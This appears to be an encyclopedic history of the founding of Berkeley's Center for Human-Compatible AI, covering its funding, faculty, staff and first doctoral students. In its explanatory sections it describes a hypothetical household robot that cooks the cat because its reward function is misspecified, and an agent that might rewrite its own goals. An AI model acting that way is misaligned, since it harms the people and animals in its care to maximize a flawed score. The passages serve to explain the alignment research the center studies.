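# The Founding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and Its First Doctoral Students

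## AI safety and the universities before 2016

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, with affiliates at other universities. The computer scientist Stuart Russell launched it in August 2016. Its stated mission is to reorient AI research "towards provably beneficial systems", meaning machines that can be shown by formal argument to behave well towards people.

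The wider field is AI safety, research on how to keep increasingly capable AI systems from doing serious harm. Before 2016, students could write a computer science doctorate on it at very few universities. Part of the reason was the technical problem itself, which a household robot can illustrate.

### A robot that cooks dinner

In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell gave the example of a domestic robot that finds hungry children and an empty fridge, and puts the cat in the oven.

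Suppose a robot earns 10 points for serving a hot dinner and loses a tenth of a point for every minute the job takes. A rule that assigns a number to each outcome is called a **reward function**. If the robot goes to the shops, dinner takes 70 minutes and scores 10 − 7 = 3. Cooking the cat, which is already in the kitchen, takes 40 minutes and scores 10 − 4 = 6, so the robot cooks the cat. The owner would have set a penalty of 1,000 points for harming the cat if she had thought of it.

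**Reinforcement learning** is the trial-and-error procedure by which a machine finds high-scoring behaviour. The robot acts, receives some reward, and shifts towards whatever has paid well. More exactly, it searches for a policy, a rule that picks an action $a$ in each situation $s$, so as to make the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

as large as possible. Here $R$ is the reward function, $t$ counts time steps, and $\gamma$ is a number a little below one that makes later rewards count for less. The procedure takes $R$ as given. Nothing in it would reveal that $R$ leaves out the cat.

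Russell (2014) stated the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge. A system that optimizes a function of $n$ variables, with an objective that depends on only $k<n$ of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. In the dinner example, changing a variable that has no weight in the score does not lower the score, so the robot will sacrifice any amount of it for a small gain in something that does count. The outcome also depends on luck, since the cat would have been safe if there had been eggs in the fridge.

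One alternative to writing the reward function by hand is **inverse reinforcement learning**, in which the machine watches someone behave and works out what score that behaviour would maximize. For example, a robot might see its owner buy cat food, pay the vet and drive to the shops whenever the fridge is empty. Most of this would be pointless if she placed no value on the cat, so the robot infers that she values it highly. The inference is never certain, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One that scores every outcome equally fits all behaviour, since it makes every action as good as any other. So the robot also needs assumptions about how people choose. If it assumes that its owner never makes mistakes, and she forgets to feed the cat one evening, it will draw the wrong conclusion about what she values. Researchers call a mismatch between what a model assumes about a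 person or a goal and what is true **misspecification**.

**Deep learning** trains a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers arranged in layers, by nudging those numbers until its outputs improve. The robot could use such a network to estimate, from a camera image of the kitchen, how much reward each possible action will bring. Using a network this way is called deep reinforcement learning. The leading example at the time was DQN, a Google DeepMind system that, according to Quanta Magazine, learned within hours to play Atari video games better than people, given only the screen and the goal of raising the score. A stronger network makes the robot better at pursuing its score but does not correct the score, so rapid progress in deep learning made Russell's old worry more pressing.

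### Where the work was

In 2015 the people working on such problems worked at a handful of small organizations. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field by a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed five. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent nonprofit, raised $1,237,557 in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford ran on about $1 million a year. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the volunteer-run Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston, and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence were too new to have budget figures. MIRI was the oldest. *Timeline of AI safety* dates its founding, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to 2000 and the Oxford institute's to 2005.

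Three of the five groups were based at universities, but none was a computer science department with doctoral places to fill. Their work also differed from most research in the field. MIRI's research relied more on formal logic and philosophy than most machine learning research did, and Open Philanthropy found that very little of the attention to these risks came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning.

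Russell had explained the gap a year earlier to the charity evaluator GiveWell, out of which Open Philanthropy grew. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), GiveWell's notes of the discussion, records that "There is little research on AI risks now." Russell said that colleagues associated the topic with science fiction and with people who lacked technical credentials, that some heard talk of risk as a technophobe's attack on their field, and that others had more immediate problems to work on. He ranked the lack of a technical framework for the research as the main obstacle, and proposed a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers, then a few years to publish a framework and get some results out of it. He expected money only after that from the usual government funders, the National Science Foundation or the defence research agency DARPA, and considered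 earlier support "conceivable but unlikely".

A doctoral student needs a question that examiners recognize as computer science, a professor willing to supervise it, and a grant to pay for five or six years of work. By Russell's account, all three were scarce in 2014, and the lack of a framework made the other two shortages worse.

Interest in AI safety was less scarce. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, took part in the GiveWell conversation. The following year the grant-maker consulted Paul Christiano, a Berkeley student, who favoured bringing more talented researchers into the field (Open Philanthropy, *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group*, 2015). Both were thinking about safety while enrolled in ordinary computer science programs.

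In 2015, Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants. FLI planned to award about $6 million in the first round, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. About 300 applicants requested nearly $100 million in total, some sixteen times the planned amount. That total somewhat overstates academic interest, because applying takes little effort and researchers can describe existing work in a new funder's terms. Still, it suggests that academics would take up the subject if someone paid. That year, Open Philanthropy listed among its questions for further study whether a philanthropist could help by supporting doctoral programs.

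### Russell's route to the problem, 2013 to 2016

Russell was an outsider on this subject even though he had co-written the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. Its first edition, in 1995, ended with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?" In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalls that the section raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. A workshop he ran in the late 1990s left him with the impression that most of his colleagues did not want to pursue the question.

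He dates the change in his view to 2013, by which time he thought the issue "possibly the most important question facing humanity". That November he tried out his ideas on an audience of mostly retired people at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including an asteroid strike, an end to ageing and a visit from aliens, and argued that superintelligent AI would be the biggest. The same year, an email from Human Rights Watch drew him into the campaign against autonomous weapons, according to TIME.

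Documents from the time support this account, which matters because *Human Compatible* gives it with six years' hindsight and people often simplify how they changed their minds. By the time of the GiveWell conversation in February 2014, Russell was on CSER's advisory board and was arguing that the risks needed immediate attention.

He did not yet have a method. According to the GiveWell notes, he doubted that a machine could be taught values through reinforcement, because somebody must still define when the reward signal fires. By November 2014 he had stated the problem compactly in mathematical terms in his Edge comment. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which thousands of people signed. Two months later, when Quanta Magazine asked how a machine could be aligned with human values, he replied that he was working on this question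 and that one answer was inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watched its owner grind beans and steam milk every morning, and then look happy, should conclude that she values coffee.

Russell took the argument to Cambridge that spring, in a public lecture for CSER. Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, lists containment and value alignment among the research problems he covered, and the abstract published by CSER includes a call for "a fundamental reorientation of the field". Russell gives more technical detail in an undated set of slides with the same title as the lecture, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. He sketches a cooperative form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine learns a reward function for several agents at once. The aim is a function whose Nash equilibria (outcomes where no agent gains by changing strategy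 alone) are the best ones for the humans. The machine would begin with a broad range of guesses about what people want, and an aversion to risk would make it explore cautiously. Russell acknowledges that people are "irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed" and that their values differ, but he points to the vast amount of evidence about how people behave and what they think of each other's behaviour.

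This was the outline of the kind of framework Russell had told GiveWell was missing, and it came in about two years, without the retreat. In 2016 he and his collaborators published it as a formal model, he taught a course on the subject with the Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan, and a large grant from Open Philanthropy let him open CHAI. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on these risks. A funder has reason to praise the person it is funding, but if the judgement is even roughly right, a student looking for a senior supervisor had very little choice. Through the center, Russell hoped to find doctoral students and postdocs and "to start training the researchers who will take this forward" (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*).

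### How a Berkeley doctorate works

CHAI could not grant degrees, so a student who wanted to work there on a computer science doctorate applied to Berkeley's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS), with transcripts, letters of recommendation, a statement of purpose and a personal history. UC Berkeley's *About the Program*, the degree guide for 2022–23, lists these requirements, and UC Berkeley EECS's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024) covers what happens after admission. Both were published after 2017, so details may have differed for CHAI's first students.

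A new student without a research adviser gets a temporary one and generally spends two semesters trying out research groups. At the end of the second semester the student declares a permanent adviser, and anyone who cannot find one has to leave the program. The adviser supervises the research, decides when the dissertation is ready, and usually provides the student's pay.

UC Berkeley's EECS department promises doctoral students full support as long as they make good progress. In the first year, this comes from a fellowship, a research appointment, or a mixture. After that, it typically comes from a research appointment with a professor, apart from some required teaching. The department's handbook tells students who are thinking of changing groups to ask whether the new adviser has funding for the next semester, and the department has only limited money for advisers who run short. The number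 of students a professor can take therefore depends heavily on the professor's grants. A five-year grant is more useful for supporting students than the same sum spread over short awards, because it covers most of a degree.

According to the guide, the doctorate normally takes 5.5 to 6 years. Students take courses, an oral preliminary examination and a qualifying examination. At the qualifying examination, the examiners expect the expertise of a third-year student "who may be only in the early stages of a research project".

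Neither document says when a first paper should appear, so any date is an estimate. The handbook encourages students to start small projects in their first year, and machine learning conferences typically take several months to publish a paper after submission. A student who entered in autumn 2017 and started quickly might therefore have a paper out late in their second autumn, in 2018. One who began in earnest only after settling on an adviser would more likely publish first in the second or third year.

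| Stage | Likely date |
|---|---|
| Application | Winter 2016–17 |
| Permanent adviser | May 2018 |
| First papers | Late 2018 to 2020, most likely 2019 |
| Third year, the level of the qualifying examination | 2019–20 |
| Graduation after 11 or 12 semesters | December 2022 to May 2023 |

That winter was the first full admissions season after CHAI's launch. A student admitted then would be in the middle of the second year at the start of 2019 and the middle of the fifth at the end of 2021, thePhD years in which most doctoral students publish most of their work.

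A group that opens funded places in one year should therefore see papers from them a couple of years later, whoever fills them. The **pipeline effect** is the part of a group's output explained by when funded training places opened, how many there were, and how long training takes. As a rough formula, let $n_c$ be the number of students who enter in year $c$, and $p(k)$ the number of papers an average student publishes $k$ years after entering. Expected student output in year $t$ is then

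$$\sum_c n_c\, p(t-c).$$

For CHAI this is a hypothesis, to be tested against the record of who arrived, when they came and what they published.

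## Money, faculty and staff, 2016 to 2021

CHAI opened with a single large grant of $5,555,550 over five years, which Open Philanthropy recommended to UC Berkeley in August 2016. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell did not plan to announce such a center without substantial new funding, so CHAI would probably not have opened that year without the grant. Open Philanthropy and Russell had discussed support for his work several times before, and they began to discuss a Berkeley center in concrete terms after Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority for 2016.

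### Why the funder wanted a university center

Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding the center concerned building a field rather than reaching any particular result. It expected the center to give curious researchers a place to learn about AI safety and people to discuss it with, and some might then make a career of it. People already working on the subject could give it more of their time. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a well-financed center at a major university would make AI safety an established part of machine learning. Russell had complained in 2014 that his colleagues associated the subject with science fiction.

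The funder was also studying how philanthropists had helped to build other fields. The study was still in progress, but the funder's impression was that new academic centers were very common in the successful cases. If they were just as common in the unsuccessful cases, the centers may have made no difference.

Open Philanthropy wrote little about doctoral students. It expected more researchers to enter the field and thought long-term funding would help Russell recruit, but it did not specify a number of doctoral places. Under the published terms, CHAI could have spent much of the grant on postdocs or senior researchers instead.

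### The founding faculty

Russell led a founding group of eight. His colleagues at Berkeley were Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan in computer science and Tom Griffiths, a professor of psychology and cognitive science. The other four were computer scientists, with Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan. The funder listed Russell's seven colleagues as "co-Principal Investigators and collaborators". A **principal investigator** is a faculty member who leads funded research and usually advises and pays doctoral students.

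A student on Berkeley's computer science doctorate would normally look for an adviser in that department, and the only founders there were Russell, Abbeel and Dragan. Four years later, Russell's *Progress Report* (2020), written with CHAI's staff, listed nine faculty investigators and 18 affiliates. Griffiths had moved to Princeton, where Tania Lombrozo was also an investigator. If none of the founders had left, they and Lombrozo account for all nine, and CHAI had added no Berkeley computer scientists at that level since its launch. Affiliates could advise students too, so this somewhat understates the supervision available. Still, the number of people who could be a CHAI student's main adviser seems to have grown much more slowly than the total number of investigators and affiliates.

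Cornell and Michigan mattered less to the Berkeley students. Russell described them as satellite groups and left their work out of his list of CHAI's main outputs. Some of that work was still close to the center's theme, such as a 2017 paper on repeated inverse reinforcement learning by Singh Baveja and two co-authors.

### What the group proposed to study

One of the four research topics suggested with the grant was value alignment through inverse reinforcement learning from several kinds of sources, such as text and video. A household robot would then learn from novels and home movies, as well as from watching its owner, that people care about cats.

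Another was how to handle goals that contain terms like "health" or "death", which machines can only partly observe and people can only partly define. The robot in the dinner example loses points for every minute it takes, which a clock can measure. No sensor measures health, and people disagree about where good health ends, so a robot protecting its owner's health has to act without being sure how well it is doing.

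The group also proposed to study the structure of human values, given that people are inconsistent and have limited time to think. For example, someone who takes the slow road to work may dislike the fast one, or may never have worked out that it is faster. The last topic, which was more philosophical, covered what an ideal system of values would look like, how to trade off one person's interests against another's, and whether values stay stable over the long term.

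This list does not mention neural networks, although learning from video would in practice have needed them. Open Philanthropy described the topics only as ones the center "may focus on", so the grant did not commit CHAI to either proofs or experiments. The terms of the founding grant do not explain any later move by the center's researchers towards deep learning.

### What the grant could buy

The grant came to $1,111,110 a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant covered 56 to 74 per cent of the first-year estimate and 16 per cent of the eventual one.

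Russell also had other funding for his own research and his students, with about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, about $280,000 from DARPA, and about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. If he had spread the first two over the same five years as the new grant, they and Leverhulme's $150,000 a year would have added about $274,000 annually, for a total near $1.39 million. That is slightly below the low end of his estimate, and he had less than that available because, as Open Philanthropy understood it, he had already committed most of this other funding or soon would.

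He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for an Expedition grant, worth roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. The funder chose not to wait for the result because final proposals were due in January 2017, a decision would take at least a few more months, and competition was stiff. The funder knew of no one else likely to give the center substantial money soon.

How many doctoral students would $5.56 million support? A rough price comes from a fellowship program that the same funder ran for machine learning students. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019), eight students shared about $2,325,000 over five years. If each held the fellowship for the full five years, that is

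$$\frac{2{,}325{,}000}{8 \times 5} \approx 58{,}000$$

dollars per student per year. Berkeley's own costs may have differed. At this price the launch grant would buy about 96 student-years, which is 19 students at a time for five years, or 16 to 17 complete doctorates at Berkeley's usual 5.5 to 6 years each.

That is an upper limit, because the center also had to pay for staff, postdocs and events. If half the grant went to students, it would have supported about ten at a time. But a center can host more students than it pays for, since some bring their own fellowships and others earn part of their funding by teaching. CHAI had roughly 25 doctoral students by September 2020. At $58,000 each, they would have cost $1.45 million a year, almost 90 per cent of CHAI's spending in 2020, so other sources presumably paid for many of them.

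### The forecast, and what CHAI spent

Open Philanthropy was experimenting at the time with recording predictions about its grants so that it could check its judgement later. For CHAI, it recorded a 50 per cent chance that two years on, in August 2018, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider the center's reputation in the field reasonably good.

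Both halves had to come true, so the funder must have thought each at least 50 per cent likely. If it considered them equally likely and unrelated, it gave each about 71 per cent, because 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5.

The grant write-up records no outcome, but readers can check the first half against published figures for CHAI's spending. The figures also include the center's planned spending and the cash and pledges it held at the end of each year.

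| Year | Planned spending | Actual spending | Cash and pledges at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | no figure | $1.45 million | about two years of expenses |
| 2019 | about $3 million | $2.0 million | $4.65 million |
| 2020 | $2.15 million | $1.65 million | $3.89 million |
| 2021 | $2.2 million | $1.25 million | about $11 million |

On these numbers, the spending half of the forecast failed, so the whole forecast failed. The funder might reasonably have counted money that other organizations spent on CHAI's behalf, but adding all of the main grant of that kind before August 2018, about $404,000, brings the 2018 total to only $1.85 million. A single miss on a 50 per cent forecast is not evidence of poor forecasting. CHAI reached $2 million a year later than the forecast required, and by 2021 it was still far below Russell's $7 million.

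At the end of 2017, CHAI was not looking for more money. In 2019 it spent about a million dollars less than it had budgeted, and the pandemic held spending down over the next two years. Grants for this work had been scarce before 2016, but from 2017 on something other than money seems to have limited CHAI, perhaps the number of advisers or the number of applicants they wanted to take.

Some of CHAI's money that looks spare in 2019 was probably reserved for the next year's stipends. The launch grant had two years left and CHAI had no renewal. A professor who admits a student takes on close to a six-year commitment, and a sensible center keeps enough in reserve to honor it.

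### The charity that hired for CHAI

CHAI received much of its practical help through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate charity that supports research on technologies that could endanger civilization. Open Philanthropy said BERI was needed because universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly. For example, if a research group wants a programmer for three months, starting next week, a university may take most of that time to create the post. A small charity can hire the programmer itself and lend them to the group.

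By mid-2017, according to Good Ventures, BERI had helped CHAI with its website and with running events. According to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017), BERI received $403,890 that July to hire contractors and part-time employees for CHAI and to help pay its own core staff. The funder mentioned that BERI might later hire research engineers, software developers and research illustrators.

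Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* (2019) records a January 2019 grant of $250,000 specifically for machine learning engineers who would work only on the CHAI collaboration. Open Philanthropy based the grant on conversations with professors and students, which had persuaded it that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. That November, Open Philanthropy gave another $705,000 to pay for one year of machine learning researchers at BERI and two years of other support for CHAI.

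The 2019 grants for machine learning engineers suggest that people at CHAI were already doing experiments, or wanted to, and needed more help. These engineers write training code, run it on many machines and find out why a network has failed to learn, which is of little use to someone proving a theorem. The grants also make it harder to attribute the experimental papers of 2019 to 2021 to the arrival of new students. With the engineers' help, students who had been at Berkeley for years could now do work that would have been too laborious before, even if their interests had not changed. It is unclear how much this mattered, since the grants show whom BERI could hire but not which papers its engineers worked on.

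The three BERI grants total $1,358,890, about a quarter of the launch grant, though some of the BERI money paid for BERI's own core staff. The funder later granted BERI $1,126,160 for a computing cluster for CHAI, mostly to buy and run machines rather than to hire people.

### Staff who were neither professors nor students

CHAI kept a small staff, with five people in September 2020. Mark Nitzberg was the executive director. Rosie Campbell left the BBC's research department in October 2017 to become assistant director, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. By 2020 Caroline Jeanmaire was director of strategic research and partnerships. She also volunteered as a guide for newcomers at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time.

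Andrew Critch, a researcher at MIRI, had taken leave to help launch CHAI and BERI. In March 2018 he became CHAI's first research scientist, a full-time researcher without a professorship. That autumn he and Russell taught a graduate course on safety and control for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Russell also named him among the people who advised CHAI's students.

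His appointment exposed the Berkeley students to MIRI's style of research. His own research in these years was mostly theory and continued work he had started before he arrived. CHAI's output thus came from others besides professors and the students they admitted.

The staff made possible an annual workshop, which first met in May 2017 with 30 people. Attendance rose to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the pandemic moved the workshop online and made it much easier to attend. Organizers chose participants largely on the recommendations of earlier ones. Russell reported that a little over half of those who came in 2020 said they had made significant changes to their work as a result. That figure is probably too high, because people who accept an invitation to such a meeting are likely to be well disposed to it, and they were describing their own behavior.

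### Other donors and the 2021 renewal

The Survival and Flourishing Fund was the next largest donor on record, though far behind. Its support for CHAI had reached nearly $780,000 by June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The fund chooses grantees in an unusual way. In the round covered by Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), six advisers worked on behalf of the fund and two wealthy donors, Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb. They used a spreadsheet of marginal value functions, which estimate how much good the next dollar would do at each organization. The advisers and donors could then simulate how the outcome would change if the donors trusted some advisers more than others.

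The EA Forum also listed a little over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which pools smaller donations, and more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, about 95 per cent of the total from the three sources.

Most of that money came in two large grants. The second was the renewal, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) dates to January 2021. A supplement to the first grant added $200,000 over two years, which CHAI planned to use for research by graduate students and postdocs.

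| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch of CHAI |
| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | Contractors, part-time and core staff |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 over two years | Machine learning researchers and other support |
| After August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 over two years | Graduate student and postdoc research |
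| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 over five years | Renewal |

Open Philanthropy updated the renewal figure in April 2024. With the updated figure, the three grants to the university add up to $17.7 million, about $600,000 more than the total for June 2022. The update therefore probably raised the renewal by about that much, from an original award of roughly $11.4 million.

At the current figure, the renewal was worth about $2.39 million a year, a little over twice the launch grant. This time Open Philanthropy said the money would allow CHAI to expand student training as well as research. The renewal showed Open Philanthropy's confidence in the center. It was the organization best placed to compare CHAI with others, but it also had the most invested in CHAI's success.

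The renewal came too late to explain much of what CHAI published between 2019 and 2021. A student admitted with its help in the next admissions season would have started in autumn 2021 and most likely first published in 2023 or later. The renewal may have helped slightly earlier, since an adviser who expects one can admit students before it arrives. But the students who wrote the papers from those three years were supported when they entered by the launch grant, Russell's older funds, or money unrelated to CHAI.

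## The first doctoral students and how they arrived

Half of the early CHAI students whose careers are easiest to trace had been admitted to Berkeley before the center opened in August 2016. The table below covers sixteen of them. Most dates come from CHAI's directory, *Our People*, which gives the years of each person's doctorate but seldom the year they joined the center. The third column therefore shows the date of each student's first visible connection with CHAI, such as a joint paper or a talk, though some probably joined sooner. In the last column, safety includes work on bias and on how robots learn what people want. A dash marks anything still uncertain.

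| Student | Berkeley doctorate | Earliest link to CHAI | Advisers | Earlier field | First safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2021 | 2016 | Russell, Dragan, Abbeel | Robot planning | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016 |
| Jaime Fisac | 2013–2018 or 2019 | 2016 | Dragan and Griffiths, for his CHAI work | Control and robotics | *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, 2017 |
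| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Autumn 2017 | Dragan, Abbeel, Russell | Programming languages | *Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018 |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | July 2018 | — | Philosophy, sociology, political theory | *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, 2018 |
| Daniel Filan | From about 2016 | 2017–18 | Russell | AI safety theory | Paper on self-modifying agents, 2016 |
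| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | July 2019 | — | Theoretical computer science | *Adversarial Policies*, 2020 |
| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | 2017 | Griffiths | Neuroscience | *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, 2017 |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2021 | — | Abbeel, Russell | Mathematics and computer science | — |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | By January 2017 | — | Computer science (Berkeley undergraduate) | *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, 2017 |
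| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | July 2018 | — | Machine learning | *Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018 |
| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | — | Russell | Computer vision and planning | — |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | — | — | — | — |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | — | Abbeel, Trevor Darrell | — | — |
| Micah Carroll | From 2019 or later | 2019 | — | Statistics (Berkeley undergraduate) | *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019 |
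| Lawrence Chan | — | 2019 | Dragan, Russell | Computer science, logic, economics | *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, 2019 |
| Rachel Freedman | — | 2020 | — | — | — |

The sources conflict on when two of the students finished. The directory lists Hadfield-Menell's doctorate as ending in 2020, but his thesis is dated summer 2021. It lists Fisac's as ending in 2018, a year before the date Russell gives. Students often take a job before they file the thesis, which may explain both discrepancies.

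The best guess for Filan's year of entry is 2016, inferred from CHAI's *Spotlights*, an undated set of student profiles. *Spotlights* lists him as a second-year student, along with Gates, who started in 2016, and lists Milli, who started in 2017, as a first-year. The profiles may not all date from the same term, because Hadfield-Menell is listed as a fourth-year student when he should have been in his fifth year.

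Hadfield-Menell's thesis was *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* and Kurutach's was *Learning, Planning, and Acting with Models*, both from 2021. CHAI's profiles of the others do not include their thesis titles.

The table of sixteen students over-represents those who arrived at CHAI first, because students who published early or have since graduated are easier to trace.

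### Russell's own student

Dylan Hadfield-Menell came to Berkeley after a master's degree at MIT to work on integrated task and motion planning for robots. A robot clearing a table needs a list of steps, such as picking up the cup and then putting the plate in the dishwasher. It also needs a stream of voltages to move its arm through those steps without hitting anything. The two problems interact, because a list that looks sensible may be impossible if the arm cannot reach the plate until the cup is gone.

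Russell returned from a sabbatical towards the end of Hadfield-Menell's first year and began talking about misaligned objectives and existential risk. About a year later, around the middle of 2015, Hadfield-Menell made the subject his main research. He gave this account in 2018 on the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. In a later interview, Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, he told the same story with looser dates and said he had come to the subject "a little bit haphazardly". Both are recollections, but they fit the documents that show Russell arguing about these risks by early 2014. CHAI's first student had therefore been working on its central problem for about a year before the center was founded.

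Hadfield-Menell also brought an idea that grew out of a course on the economics of incentives, which he took in his last year as an undergraduate to complete a concentration in economics. The course dealt with the principal–agent problem, which is how one person (the principal) can get another (the agent) to act on her behalf when she cannot spell out or observe everything she wants. For example, a shop owner who pays her manager by the number of sales may find that he has sold everything at a loss. Hadfield-Menell came to see the designer of an AI system as the principal and the system as the agent, and "principal–agent" ended up in the title of his thesis.

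In the acknowledgements of *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) thanks his three advisers. He credits Dragan with teaching him to be rigorous about experiments, Russell with teaching him careful research and clear writing, and Abbeel with giving him the chance to develop as a mentor and pushing him out of his comfort zone. Although he is the student most closely identified with CHAI, the center is one of ten sources of support he lists, which also include a Berkeley fellowship, a National Science Foundation fellowship, OpenAI and several military research agencies.

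### The class of spring 2016

Russell and Dragan's 2016 graduate seminar on human-compatible AI drew about 20 doctoral students from several disciplines and five undergraduates, according to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*. The group kept meeting weekly after the course ended and was still doing so that September. When the launch grant arrived in August, Russell already had a circle of interested students, many of whom presumably had advisers and funding elsewhere.

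Jaime Fisac, one of the doctoral students, was then in his third year, working on control and robotics with a particular interest in collision avoidance. In that field, safety usually means guaranteeing that a machine never enters a state the engineer has ruled out, such as a crash. Russell and Dragan's course was about what happens when the engineer has ruled out the wrong things or left something out.

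Russell dates Fisac's interest in CHAI to the course. Fisac then regularly attended the center's seminar and worked with Dragan, Griffiths, Gates and Hadfield-Menell on a model of how a person might deliberately teach a robot what she wants. He also continued to work in his old field. By Russell's count, 12 of the 21 papers Fisac wrote between July 2016 and September 2020 dealt with CHAI's goals, and most of the rest concerned safety in the older sense. Russell had some reason to count generously, because he was reporting to donors as the center's director.

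Smitha Milli was a computer science undergraduate at Berkeley when she became involved with CHAI. Russell names her among the students who became interested in its work partly through its courses. She must have taken the 2016 course, since the next did not run until autumn 2018, long after she began collaborating with Russell. *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), a set of slides from that January, lists her as one of five collaborators, three of whom were professors.

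As an undergraduate, Milli worked with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell on when a robot should disobey an order, and was first author of the resulting paper. She interned at OpenAI in the summer of 2017 and started her doctorate at Berkeley that autumn. Her first safety paper came more than a year before the earliest date the usual timetable would suggest for a student who entered in 2017.

### A change of field in the fourth year

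Rohin Shah began his doctorate in 2014 in programming languages. He worked with Ras Bodik on program synthesis, in which a computer takes a description of what a program should do and searches for a program that does it. The description may be just a few examples. Someone who asks for a program that turns 2 into 4 and 3 into 9 probably wants to square the number, but multiplying by 5 and subtracting 6 also fits both examples. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because many reward functions can fit the same observed behavior.

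According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*, Shah moved because he became convinced that it was important to build safe, aligned AI, a reason unrelated to this resemblance. Machine Ethics' *AI alignment with Rohin Shah* confirms that he joined CHAI in autumn 2017, at the start of his fourth year. The Future of Life Institute later described him as working with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell.

A doctoral student who changes fields in his fourth year gives up much of his earlier work and, at Berkeley, has to find a new adviser who can fund him. Shah lost little or no time by switching. He finished in 2020, after six years, which is about the normal length of a Berkeley doctorate. He presented his first paper in the new field in July 2018, within a year of the move.

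By then he had also started the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research, which CHAI's *News* (2018) announced that April. Summarizing other people's papers every week must have been an efficient way for a newcomer to learn the subject. By September 2020 the newsletter was available in English and Mandarin and had more than 1,700 subscribers. Its team of 12 had summarized almost 1,500 papers.

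Shah said in a long podcast interview, *Rohin Shah on DeepMind and trying to fairly hear out both AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), that CHAI had been basically "the one place where you could do a safety-based PhD". He made the remark in passing, some six years after he joined, and he had benefited from being there. A determined student could also have worked on a safety problem elsewhere under another name. But his remark is consistent with what funders found when they surveyed the field in 2015, and CHAI was a practical choice for him because it was at the university where he had already enrolled.

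Other students came from more distant fields and stayed in their departments. Gates was taking a doctorate in neuroscience with Griffiths and studied how people infer each other's beliefs and intentions. Gilbert, who had trained in philosophy, sociology and political theory, took his degree in machine ethics and epistemology. Dennis made a switch more like Shah's, from theoretical computer science. He entered Berkeley in 2016, but the date of his switch is unclear.

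### Arriving with the question already in mind

Daniel Filan had written about AI safety before he reached CHAI. In 2016 he worked with Tom Everitt, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter on the possibility that an advanced AI might rewrite its own code to give itself easier goals. For example, a household robot that earns points for serving dinner could reprogram itself to earn them for sitting still. Filan and his co-authors concluded that an agent will avoid such changes if, and only if, it foresees their effects and judges them by its current goals. Such a robot would see that after the change it would serve no dinner, and would judge that a bad result.

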